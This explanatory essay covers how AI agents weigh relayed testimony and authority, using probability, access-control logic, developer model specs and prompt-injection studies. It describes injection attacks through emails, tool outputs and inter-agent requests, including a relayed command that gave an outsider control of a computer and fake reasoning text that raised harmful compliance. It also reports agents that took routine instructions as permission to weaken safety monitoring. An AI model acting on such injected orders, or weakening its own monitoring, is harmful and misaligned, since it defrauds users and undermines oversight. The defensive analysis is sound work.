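A single figure for credibility doesn't show whether a reporter tends to miss true claims or to invent false ones. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, a 1982 study of court testimony by Schum and Martin, therefore uses two rates. Let h be the probability that a reporter says "yes" if the claim is true, and f the probability that the reporter says "yes" if it is false. The likelihood ratio, h/f, measures how much a "yes" is worth. By Bayes' rule, the hearer multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio. With h at 0.9 and f at 0.1, a "yes" turns even odds into 9 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 into only 1 to 11.

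Now let reporter 1 observe the event and reporter 2 hear only reporter 1. For reporter 2, h₂ is the probability of saying "yes" after reporter 1 has said it, and f₂ is the probability of saying "yes" when reporter 1 has not. If the claim is true, a final "yes" can come about in two ways. Reporter 1 gets it right and reporter 2 passes it on, with probability h₁h₂, or reporter 1 misses it and reporter 2 says "yes" anyway, with probability (1 − h₁)f₂. The same reasoning with f₁ in place of h₁ covers a false claim, so the likelihood ratio of the whole chain is

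(h₁h₂ + (1 − h₁)f₂) / (f₁h₂ + (1 − f₁)f₂)

Suppose each reporter says "yes" more often when "yes" is correct than when it isn't. The top of the fraction equals f₂ + h₁(h₂ − f₂), and the bottom equals f₂ + f₁(h₂ − f₂). Without the leading f₂ in each, the ratio would be h₁/f₁. Adding the same positive amount to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than one makes it smaller, so the chain's ratio can't exceed h₁/f₁. It can't exceed h₂/f₂ either, because the top and bottom are both weighted averages of h₂ and f₂, so the top is at most h₂ and the bottom is at least f₂.

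So a relayer that only repeats what it hears cannot improve on its origin. If it never invents a report, f₂ is zero and the ratio stays at exactly h₁/f₁, even if the relayer drops half of the reports it receives. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result for chains of AI agents. Each lossy step multiplies the signal by a factor below one, so extra steps help only if they bring in new evidence from tools, retrieval or verification.

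Strong language models come close to the ideal repeater. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote briefs containing twelve facts each and had a chain of six model calls rewrite them, each seeing only the previous version. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every message format. Most of the loss occurred in the first rewrite, so there was little of the steady decay that Hooper assumed. With a very small model, between 61% and 82% of the facts survived.

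Zeng also replaced a name with a wrong one halfway along chains of the small model. The wrong name reached the end of 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. Zeng points out that no relayer could have corrected it, because nothing else in the message indicated the right name.

A relayer that checks the claim itself can generate knowledge as well as transmit it. If the check's errors are independent of the origin's, the hearer can multiply h₁/f₁ by the check's own ratio, and the limit no longer applies.

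### Order

A cautious reporter, C, has h = 0.6 and f = 0.01, and a talkative one, D, has h = 0.95 and f = 0.05. A "yes" from C alone has a ratio of 60, and one from D alone has a ratio of 19. If C observes the event and D relays the report, the chain's ratio is 0.59/0.059, or 10. If D observes and C relays, it is 0.5705/0.0395, or about 14.4.

The difference comes from invented reports. When the claim is false and C comes first, C nearly always stays silent, but D still says "yes" one time in twenty. These inventions make up more than four fifths of the false reports that reach the hearer. When C comes last, it seldom invents any. An agent that summarises for others should therefore err towards leaving out claims it isn't sure it read.

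Inventions reduce the value of rare reports the most. Schum and Martin warn that a ratio alone does not show how rare an event is. An origin with rates of 0.06 and 0.001 has the same ratio of 60 as C, but after D relays its report, the ratio falls to about 2.

Some writers on argument say that a chain is as strong as its weakest link. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, reject this as a rule for testimony, partly because it ignores the order of the links. In the example, the weaker link has a ratio of 19, and the whole chain has a lower ratio in either order. Schum and Martin themselves wrote that the position of a weak link makes no difference, provided that each step depends only on the one before. Prevost and Lhuilier had found the same for witnesses who err equally often in both directions. But position does matter for C and D, who err more often in one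 direction than in the other.

Phillips and Hahn (2025), in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, asked lay people what happens when two witnesses of different reliability swap places in a chain of hearsay. About 75% got it wrong, and 49% thought the order made no difference.

### The supplier's notice

Suppose a company has 1,000 suppliers. In one year, five of them change banks and send a notice, and fraudsters impersonating five others send false notices. The false notices make the same claim as the genuine ones, so even if the mail agent reports all ten accurately, a reported notice has only a one in two chance of being genuine. If the agent also misreads an ordinary email as an eleventh notice, the chance falls to five in eleven.

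The notice is strong evidence. Every supplier that changes banks sends one, and only 5 of the other 995 appear to, so a notice is 199 times as likely when a supplier has changed banks as when it hasn't. But the odds of a change were 1 to 199 to begin with, so the notice raises them only to even.

Now the assistant has someone call the supplier on the number in the company's own files. If the call confirms a real change 98% of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 1% of the time, then on average 4.9 of the five genuine notices and 0.05 of the five false ones pass. A confirmed notice is therefore genuine about 99% of the time. If the call does not confirm the change, the probability that the notice is genuine falls to about 2%. Calling the number printed in the email would be useless, because the fraudster would answer and confirm every time.

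A second copy of the email adds nothing either, because a fraudster can send two as easily as a supplier can. An assistant that mistook the copy for an independent notice would multiply the odds by 199 again and reach 99.5%, which is more confidence than the phone call gives.

### When an attacker chooses the message

These sums treat each rate as fixed, but the five impersonations were made by people who wanted money, and they may try more often if the scheme pays. If there are 45 impersonations the next year, only one notice in ten will be genuine, even though neither the mail agent nor the wording has changed. If fraudsters impersonated all 995 suppliers that had not changed banks, even a notice confirmed by phone would be genuine only a third of the time, because about ten false notices would get through alongside 4.9 real ones. A check that is good enough for a few attempts may therefore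 be inadequate against an automated campaign.

The mail agent's rates are not fixed either, since its record on ordinary mail is a poor guide to how it handles mail an attacker has written to mislead it. On such mail, f may be close to 1. Laplace saw a version of this problem in his own formulas, which assume that a lying witness has no motive for choosing one ticket over another. He thought it would be very difficult to include such motives.

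Some of the evidence on language models concerns faulty tools. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when the error matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. Tests that replace a correct result with an arbitrary wrong value can miss this effect. A fraudster who has read a supplier's old invoices can write a notice that fits what the assistant already expects.

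A designer can instead ask how hard it would be to produce the same report if the claim were false. An email about a new account is very easy to fake, so its value depends on how many people try, which nobody can measure in advance. To fake the confirmation, an attacker would have to take over the supplier's phone line or alter the company's files beforehand. It makes sense to base the decision on the evidence that is hard to fake and to use the email only as a reason to seek it. This undervalues many honest emails, but for a payment the extra check takes only a few minutes on the phone.

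### Reports with a common source

Pilditch and colleagues distinguish three ways that reports can depend on one another. Reporters may use the same evidence, talk to each other or share a background, as two doctors with the same training do. All three can produce agreement, but they need different corrections.

In their example of shared evidence, a hearer at first thinks a storm is as likely as not, and then two friends each say it is coming. If each friend has seen a separate forecast that is right 80% of the time, their agreement raises the probability to 82%. If both saw the same forecast, it rises to 76%. The second friend still helps a little, because the first might have misread the forecast. But once the hearer is certain what the forecast was, the probability is 80%, and more friends repeating the forecast cannot raise it. The rule for chains applies here too, since the friends are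 relayers and the forecast is their origin. Similarly, a hundred agents that have all read the false notice can establish only that the notice exists.

When sources share a background, how much to discount their agreement depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If the errors follow a normal distribution, k sources with an error correlation of ρ are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models acting as judges. They estimated that the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches the formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even larger loss in a panel drawn from seven model families, and the panel did not perform meaningfully better than its best member.

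Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. If an assistant asks three models whether a notice looks genuine, their answers are therefore weaker evidence than three independent checks.

Counting each source once discards evidence when reports from the same source are only partly dependent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact weights for three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. The three are worth 3 independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 if the errors are perfectly correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly right when the prompt stated how the reports depended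 on one another. They followed an instruction to count each source once, which made their answers worse when the errors were uncorrelated. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three perfectly correlated reports a weight of 2.9, and the same instruction improved its answers in that case.

Outside an experiment, nobody states how the reports are correlated, and an attacker has every reason to hide it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested older models with news reports that made false claims about invented people. Microsoft's small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when it saw one report and 90% when it saw three identical reports under different outlets' names. Adding a note that all three came from one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims with three identical reports, but none when the note was added.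 When the three reports were worded differently, Gemini accepted all the claims without a note and 36% with a note that they were rewrites of one story.

Metales and colleagues then ran software that groups copies and shows the model one report from each group, which reduced the number of lies the model accepted. A detector that looked for similar text caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. A test that looked for new names in each report caught most of the rewrites. Neither method helps against sources that agree on a lie without copying each other's text. Such sources are also a problem for software that requires independent corroboration before an agent can act.

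People also have trouble with common sources, and they don't always err in the same direction. Schum and Martin asked 20 participants to weigh trial evidence, and the participants gave a second witness who repeated the first witness's testimony as much weight as the first. The repeated testimony counted for less when they judged the same evidence piece by piece. Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch found the opposite error in *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, where people consistently gave corroborating reports too little weight. A general instruction to be more sceptical of agreement would therefore make this second error worse, even as it corrected the first.

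When a relayer merges reports, it becomes harder to tell which ones share a source. Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who listens to the other two and then says only that a storm is coming. Danny's report should count for more if it is based on two forecasts than if it is based on one, but a hearer can't tell which from the report. A Bayesian network, the standard tool for such calculations, can't work out the adjustment either. Someone has to specify how Danny's answer depends on what the others said, and that input is the same in both cases unless somebody who knows about the shared forecast changes it by hand. The assistant faces the same problem when a mail agent writes "two messages confirm the new account". Unless the summary also records who sent each message, the assistant should give that line no more weight than a single email.

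## Does a relayed instruction or approval carry the sender's authority?

Suppose the mail agent's summary also includes the line "The user approved the payment." The assistant can weigh this claim like any other, and if the mail agent rarely makes up such lines, somebody probably did write an approval. But the assistant also has to know who wrote it and whether that person had the right to approve this payment, because relaying a message accurately doesn't give its writer any more authority.

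A claim is more likely to be true when more independent witnesses support it, but an instruction doesn't gain authority just because more people give it. Ten strangers have no more right to order a payment than one does. Some companies require two signatures on a large payment, so two people can approve together what neither could approve alone, but only because the company made that rule.

### Quoting someone and speaking for them

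Computer scientists worked on this problem in the early 1990s, when a file server might receive a request from a workstation that claimed to act for a user. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, developed a logic for deciding whether the server should grant it. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, described a related theory and a system that implements it. In the logic, anything that can make a statement is a speaker, including a person, a program or a cryptographic key. (The original word is "principal", which has a narrower meaning in AI.) It needs only a few expressions:

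- "U says r" means that U makes the statement r, which may be a claim or a command.
- "M|U", pronounced "M quoting U", is a speaker in its own right. "(M|U) says r" means that M says that U says r.
- "M speaks for U" means that whatever M says counts as something U has said.
- "U controls r" means that if U says r, then r holds. If r is a command, this puts U on the list of speakers whom the server obeys on r.

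Each statement can have its own list, so the logic can separate believing a sender from obeying it. For example, a supplier can be on the list for "our account number is 20861" but not the one for "pay invoice 4417".

Let U be the user, M the mail agent and r the command to pay invoice 4417. The assistant's list for r has one entry, "U controls r". The summary gives the assistant "M says (U says r)", which is the same as "(M|U) says r". To use its list, the assistant needs "U says r", and the logic has no general rule for deriving that from "M says (U says r)". If it did, any program could give orders in anybody's name by quoting them.

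The user can let M|U speak for U. Anything the mail agent attributes to the user then counts as the user's word, so "U says r" follows, and the list entry gives r. The user has to make this grant, because the mail agent's own claim to speak for the user is just another statement by the mail agent. The grant would also give a lot of power to a program that reads strangers' email.

If the assistant trusts every report the mail agent makes of what the user said, the danger is as great as if the mail agent could speak for the user. In the logic, this trust is the assumption "M controls (U says r)" for every r. An assistant that assumes this will carry out any order the mail agent attributes to the user, provided that the user could have given it. A designer can grant this trust without noticing, even while trying to avoid letting the mail agent speak for the user.

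Abadi and colleagues prefer a narrower arrangement. The user signs a certificate stating that M is a delegate. The certificate and the quotation together give "(M for U) says r", where "M for U" is a new compound speaker, and the server checks whether that speaker is on its list. The server can therefore grant the delegate less than it grants the user. In their example, a server refuses to let a workstation known to be malicious read a user's files, even though the user has logged on to it. Similarly, a company could let the mail agent accept meetings for the user but not approve payments.

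The line in the summary also leaves out a speaker. The mail agent got the claim that the user approved from an email, E, rather than from the user, so the full form is "(M|E|U) says r". Without E, the assistant can't see that it should check the email. The fabricated threads in the August invoice campaign would produce this kind of line.

In a longer chain, each delegate has to appoint the next. If user U delegates to agent B, and B hands the task to agent C, B must state on U's behalf that C is a delegate for "B for U". C then acts as "C for (B for U)". Abadi and colleagues show that this is stronger than "(C for B) for U", which looks equivalent. In the weaker form, C need not have checked that B is U's delegate, or even that U exists. An agent that accepts a task from another agent and describes it as "for the user" is often in this weaker position.

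The logic leaves out time, including how a server can tell a recent message from a copy of an old one, so a real system also needs dates and serial numbers. Without them, someone could reuse a genuine approval from March to authorise a second payment in April.

### The confused deputy

An agent can have valid authority from its user and still use it for someone else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to files there.

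Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same system directory. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy found no simple check that would have prevented this. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to every file in the system directory, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there, and protecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and could not indicate which it was using. It used the operators' permission to open a file that the user had named.

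Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who has no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

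The GitHub and ServiceNow attacks have the same structure, since the attacker's text named the action and somebody else's permissions carried it out.

Capabilities would help with the GitHub case if the owner gave the agent access only to the public repository for that task. They help less when a task needs both repositories. Hardy's compiler would always use the right capability for debugging output because a programmer wrote it that way. A language model chooses a tool each time, and the text it reads influences that choice. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk connect protection from confused deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns what untrusted input may influence.

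An agent can't ignore all untrusted input, because it needs details that the user didn't supply. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to take the file's identifier from a search result. Using the identifier only fills in a detail of what the user authorised, but if the result also contains an instruction to send a copy to another address, following it would extend the agent's authority. The paper's system, SARA, checks actions against the user's request and evidence from earlier authorised steps, and a value does not gain authority by appearing repeatedly in the history. In the four main test settings, attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time.

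The supplier's new account number is harder to classify. It fills in a detail of a payment the user requested, but if the account belongs to a fraudster, the money goes to someone the user never meant to pay. The assistant's authority to make the payment therefore depends on who owns the account, which can't be determined from the user's request.

### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out Anthropic's rules for its Claude models. It names three types of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Documents, search results and tool results are not principals, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but act on what the user wants.

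The constitution treats whether to believe a source separately from whether to follow its instructions. Askell and colleagues say that Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. A tool can therefore be highly credible without having any authority.

An agent's authority depends on its role in the conversation. When a Claude model acts as an orchestrator, dividing a task among other models called subagents, it counts as their operator or user. The subagents' replies count as information. So if a subagent reports that "the user approved the payment", the orchestrator still has to verify that report before relying on it for anything serious.

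This protects the orchestrator better than it protects the subagents. An orchestrator that obeys instructions injected into an email may pass the attacker's order to a subagent, which then receives the order from its own principal. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt as their instructions become more harmful, but an order to pay an invoice looks routine. The logic of delegation handles this case better, because the subagent would treat the orchestrator as the user's delegate, with only the powers the user gave it.

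Askell and colleagues also discuss text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator. Without verification, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's level of trust. Claude can be less wary if the text asks it to be more cautious, since it would accept that request from the user anyway. The same reasoning suggests that an agent needs less proof for a relayed order to hold a payment than for one to make it. A false order to hold a payment can also do damage, but the company can usually still make the payment late.

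OpenAI leaves more room for implied authority. Its Model Spec contains a chain of command, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 update ranked authority in the order root, system, developer, user and guideline, and required agents to act only within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, explicitly or implicitly. In October 2025, OpenAI added that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

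This exception makes sense when a user asks a coding agent to install a program, because the user presumably wants the agent to follow the installation guide. In effect, the user has delegated a small part of the task to whoever wrote the guide. But the agent has to infer that delegation, and an attacker can write text that makes the inference look reasonable.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the Model Spec, which is built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an updated chain of command and a new part on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. Even if a model treats context as evidence of the user's wishes rather than as a command, an attacker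 may be able to influence it without giving any order, by planting a false memory that the user always approves a particular supplier's invoices.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so the Spec describes OpenAI's aims for them. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

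Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to a September 2026 report in THE Journal. An assistant that followed the draft would leave an invoice unpaid if it couldn't establish who had approved it.

Critics find some of this guidance thin. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, which summarises a discussion among about 15 people on the evening after the January text came out, says the constitution "doesn't really consider inter-agent and inter-model communication". That is slightly unfair, since the constitution has a passage on orchestrators, but the passage is short, and Askell and colleagues said they would probably provide more detail on such settings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples in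 OpenAI's document have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

A commenter on the January discussion replied that Anthropic is deliberately relying on character and judgement because no document can cover every case. This is a good answer for unusual moral dilemmas but a weaker one for payment approvals. Payments meet two conditions under which Askell and colleagues say clear rules make most sense: errors have severe consequences, and a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

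### Carrying authority outside the text

A written rule can only help if the agent still knows where an approval came from. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu found that ordinary summaries and stored notes often keep the claim that an action is authorised but lose the warning that nobody has verified it. Telling the reviewing model to reject unverified approvals worked for some models but not others. Hu recommends storing an approval's status as structured data attached to the claim, so it doesn't depend on how an agent words its summary.

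Delegation tokens go further by providing a signed record of who has allowed whom to act, for what purpose and until when, much like the certificates of Abadi and colleagues. Each agent that hands on a task adds a signed entry. In the supplier example, the payment service would read a chain from the user to the assistant to a payments agent and refuse the request if any step were missing. This prevents an agent from claiming a delegation that nobody gave it, provided the service can link each signature to the right agent.

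Tokens can also remain valid after they are needed. Abadi and colleagues point out that a user's certificate may be valid for hours after the user has left a workstation, which gives an attacker time to take over the machine and misuse the certificate. They solve this by tying the certificate to an extra key that the workstation erases when the user leaves, so nobody can use the certificate even though it is still valid.

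A token that records every step can't stop a properly appointed agent from being fooled, so it also makes sense to limit what each agent can do. Some credentials let a holder add restrictions but not remove them. In a design called a macaroon, the issuer uses a secret key to compute a fingerprint of the credential. To pass on a weaker version, a holder adds a restriction, such as "only invoices under $500", and computes a new fingerprint using the old one as the key. The holder then passes on the restricted credential with the new fingerprint but keeps the old one back. The next agent can add restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove one without the earlier fingerprint. The issuer can check the final fingerprint by recomputing the whole series from its secret key.

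Such a credential would have limited the ServiceNow attack. If the first agent had held permission only to read and update one support ticket, it could have passed only that permission to the powerful agent it recruited for the task, and the attacker's instruction to send email would have failed. Such credentials do not prevent misuse within their limits, such as a false invoice for $400.

*Authorization you build*, a set of slides from the University of Texas, recommends even narrower approvals, each covering one exact effect in one exact state and never a goal. For example, an approval should say "Pay $8,200 to account 20861 for invoice 4417, once, today" rather than "Pay the supplier", because an agent given only that goal could pay the wrong account, pay the wrong amount or pay twice. The software should also check the conditions again just before it acts and keep a receipt afterwards.

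In the supplier example, the payment software would show the user those details on a screen that neither the assistant nor the mail agent can alter. If the user approves, the software signs a fingerprint of the details and sends it to the payment service, which pays only if the fingerprint matches the transfer it is about to make and nobody has used the approval before. If an injected instruction changed the account number after the approval, the fingerprint would not match and the service would not pay. The service would not need to rely on the mail agent's line about what the user approved, because it would have "U says r" directly from the user.

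Software can apply the same idea to groups of people. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a check on proposed changes to software projects on GitHub. A policy file sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the project and where Claude may approve. The check reads the policy from the project's main version and applies the strictest rule that fits, so an agent can't loosen the policy in the same change it wants approved.

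All of this depends on people reading what they approve. *Approval is not oversight* (Unless, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures showing that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little, but human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. A company that asks for exact approval of every small action may therefore get less careful approvals. It would probably do better to set limits for routine actions in advance and request approval only for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

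Even a careful user can approve payment to the wrong account if the mail agent has reported the fraudster's notice as fact. The user may see the new number on the screen, remember the notice and approve the payment. The approval would be genuine, exact and within the user's authority, but the money would still go to the fraudster. Someone has to phone the supplier to check the number before the user sees the request.

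## Can a model learn to weigh content by its source?

A company could rely on the model to treat a stranger's email differently from its user's request. This requires little change to the software around the model, and the model can respond sensibly to cases nobody planned for. But it works only if the model can tell who wrote each piece of text and acts accordingly.

### Showing the model where text comes from

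The basic method uses role markers to separate the user's turn from a tool result. Outsiders normally can't insert genuine markers, because the software reserves them. The method assumes that a marker still affects how the model reads text thousands of words after it.

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, makes untrusted text look different from the rest of the prompt. The simplest version puts delimiters around the text. A stronger version, datamarking, replaces every space with an unusual character, so that "please pay today" becomes "please^pay^today". A third version encodes the text so that it doesn't look like ordinary sentences but a capable model can still read it. The system prompt explains the mark and tells the model never to follow instructions in marked text.

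Spotlighting assumes that the software can identify untrusted text, that attackers can't imitate the mark and that the model follows the explanation. In the supplier example, the software would mark every email in the inbox, which wouldn't help the assistant tell the supplier from the fraudster. The mail agent's summary would also reach the assistant unmarked unless someone had classified that agent's output as untrusted.

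OpenAI researchers proposed training on an instruction hierarchy in the same year. They trained a model on conversations in which instructions from different levels agreed or conflicted. The model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that were consistent with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that weren't. This training turns a developer's written rules about authority into learned behavior, but it relies on that behavior carrying over to attacks that were not in the training examples.

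Other researchers tried to give instructions and data separate channels. In StruQ, another 2024 design, the software puts the instruction and the data in two slots, removes anything resembling a slot marker from the data, and uses a model trained to obey only the instruction slot. The model still receives both slots as one token sequence. A 2025 design called ASIDE changes the model itself. Language models turn each token into a list of numbers, and ASIDE rotates the lists for data tokens, so the word "pay" enters the network in one form as an instruction and in another as data. An attacker who controls only the words can't undo the rotation. But the model still has to learn what the rotation means, and a company that rents a model from a developer can't add it.

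All four methods concern obedience. Even if they worked perfectly, they would not help the assistant decide whether to believe the new account number.

### Style and role

A model might resist an injected command because it recognises the text as tool output, or because the command resembles attacks it saw in training. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that current models rely mostly on the resemblance to known attacks. If they are right, a new kind of attack should succeed even when the text is correctly marked as tool output.

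To test this, they put the same passages of ordinary web text inside each of five role markers, for the system prompt, the user, the model's private reasoning, its answer and a tool result. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect on those activations.

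Next they applied the classifier to real conversations in four open models. When they put users' messages inside tool markers, the classifier gave the messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. In a separate conversation about gardening, it gave passages of model reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% when everything was marked as user text. Writing in the style of a role therefore has much the same effect inside these models as the role's marker, and a stronger effect when the two conflict.

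Ye and colleagues tested whether this affects behaviour by writing text in the style of a model's private reasoning that argued for complying with a harmful request. Six OpenAI models almost never complied with the requests alone, but did so about 60% of the time when this text was added. Absurd arguments did nearly as well as plausible ones, so the models were probably not being persuaded. When another model reworded the text to keep the argument but lose the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

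They also ran 1,000 more conventional injections. The web pages all contained the same hidden order to upload a secret file, but introduced it in different ways. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group that the classifier rated least like user text and 70% of the time in the group it rated most like user text. An attacker could raise the rating just by writing that the next passage came from the user.

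This is good evidence that markers alone are a weak defence, at least in the models tested. The classifier results come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate roles better. Ye and colleagues did not apply the classifier to models with rotated data tokens or to text with Spotlighting. Datamarking may work partly because models respond to style, since "please^pay^today" doesn't look like something a user would type.

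Relying on familiar attack patterns also causes problems for honest users. An assistant that has learned to distrust any request to change bank details, regardless of who is asking, will resist such requests from its own user.

### Requests from other agents

Messages between agents are a hard case for these methods, because one agent often has good reason to do what another asks. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 models that were current in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack was a command to unpack and run a program that would give an outsider control of the computer. It reached the model in one of three ways:

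- When the user typed the command, 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) ran it.
- When the command was in white text in a document that the agent retrieved, 15 (83.3%) ran it.
- When one agent read the document and asked a second agent to run the command, all 18 did.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 refused the command when it came from the document but ran it when it came from another agent. Llama 4 had refused it from the user too. Five models ran the command for the user even though they had identified it as malicious.

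The researchers tried six versions of the attack up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if any attempt succeeded, so a score of 100% doesn't mean the attack always works. But this lenient scoring can't explain the whole difference between the settings, because the best single version succeeded against 78% of the models when sent through a document and all of them when sent through another agent.

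Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Their design can't quite show this, because two other things changed along with the sender. The second agent's only job was to carry out what the first agent sent, so it may have been following its instructions rather than trusting agents in general. It also received the command without the pushy wording that surrounded it in the document, so it had less reason to be suspicious. The result is the same for the computer's owner, since a stranger's command still reached the second agent with the first agent's authority.

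In a follow-up with three of the models, the researchers gave the agents a tool meant only to test a network connection. The attack through a second agent then failed, because that agent picked out the network address it needed and dropped the rest. The other two routes still worked, because the models passed an extra command to the tool along with the address. When the researchers replaced this tool with a file-search tool that can also start other programs, all three models ran the attacker's command, even through a second agent. Giving agents a narrow tool therefore protects against these attacks, but only if the tool can't be used to run other commands.

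One possible defence is to score each message before an agent acts on it. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai et al., 2025) presents A-Trust, a system that does this using attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next step. Attention is divided among "heads", which weight the earlier tokens differently. A-Trust runs the message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and records how strongly each of its 32 heads attends to the message, averaged over the model's layers. Six simple classifiers then use those 32 numbers to estimate whether the message fails on factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity or language quality.

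He and colleagues trained the classifiers on more than 20,000 messages, each with one of these faults or none. In groups of agents under four kinds of attack, A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages, and it wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack. A model asked to rate messages on the same six points caught only 50% to 68%. In one set-up, an attack that made the agents refuse their tasks succeeded 94.6% of the time without A-Trust and 23.5% with it. A-Trust helped less against attacks that planted errors. In the same set-up, agents under one such attack got 74.5% of physics questions wrong without A-Trust and 49.1% with it, compared with 39.6% when there was no attack.

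He and colleagues suggest that a model's attention reveals faults that its stated ratings miss. That may be true, but they took the attention from Llama and the ratings from GPT-4o, so they didn't compare the two within one model.

None of the six criteria concerns who wrote the message. A fraudster's notice can be relevant, consistent, unbiased, clear and well written, so only the accuracy score could catch it. That score is the weakest of the six, and at the chosen threshold it wrongly flagged a third of acceptable messages. He et al. therefore pass uncertain cases to a model with web search, but a web search is unlikely to find a supplier's current account number.

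A-Trust comes closest to judging sources when it keeps a record for each agent. It removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries were flagged, and in the tests this rule removed every compromised agent and no honest ones. But the record covers the agent that relays the content, not the original source, so a mail agent that accurately passes on one false notice among hundreds of good summaries would still have a good record.

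He and colleagues argue, without testing it, that attackers can't tailor messages to A-Trust because they can't see its scores. The argument seems weak. Llama 3.1 is free to download and the researchers have released their data and code, so an attacker could build a close copy of A-Trust and test messages on it.

### Which source a model believes

An assistant that never takes orders from an email still has to decide how much to believe it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, studied how 13 models settle disagreements between sources. In one test, two sources made opposite claims, and the prompt said that seven of one source's eight earlier reports had proved correct but only four of the other's. The researchers asked which source had the better record and, in a separate session, which claim the model supported. Then they swapped the two records and measured how much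 the model's choices changed. Six of the models recognised the better record almost perfectly but differed enormously in how much they used it:

| Model | Recognised the better record | Change in choices after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

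Zhang and colleagues don't say which choice is correct, since nothing in the prompt settles the disagreement. But a source that is right half the time on a two-way question provides no information. If nothing else separates the claims, the odds favour the better source by seven to one. A model that has to choose should therefore follow that source every time, but only GPT-6 Sol did. The difference between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.4 suggests that newer models may be improving, although Qwen3.8 made no more use of the records than two earlier Qwen models of the same size did.

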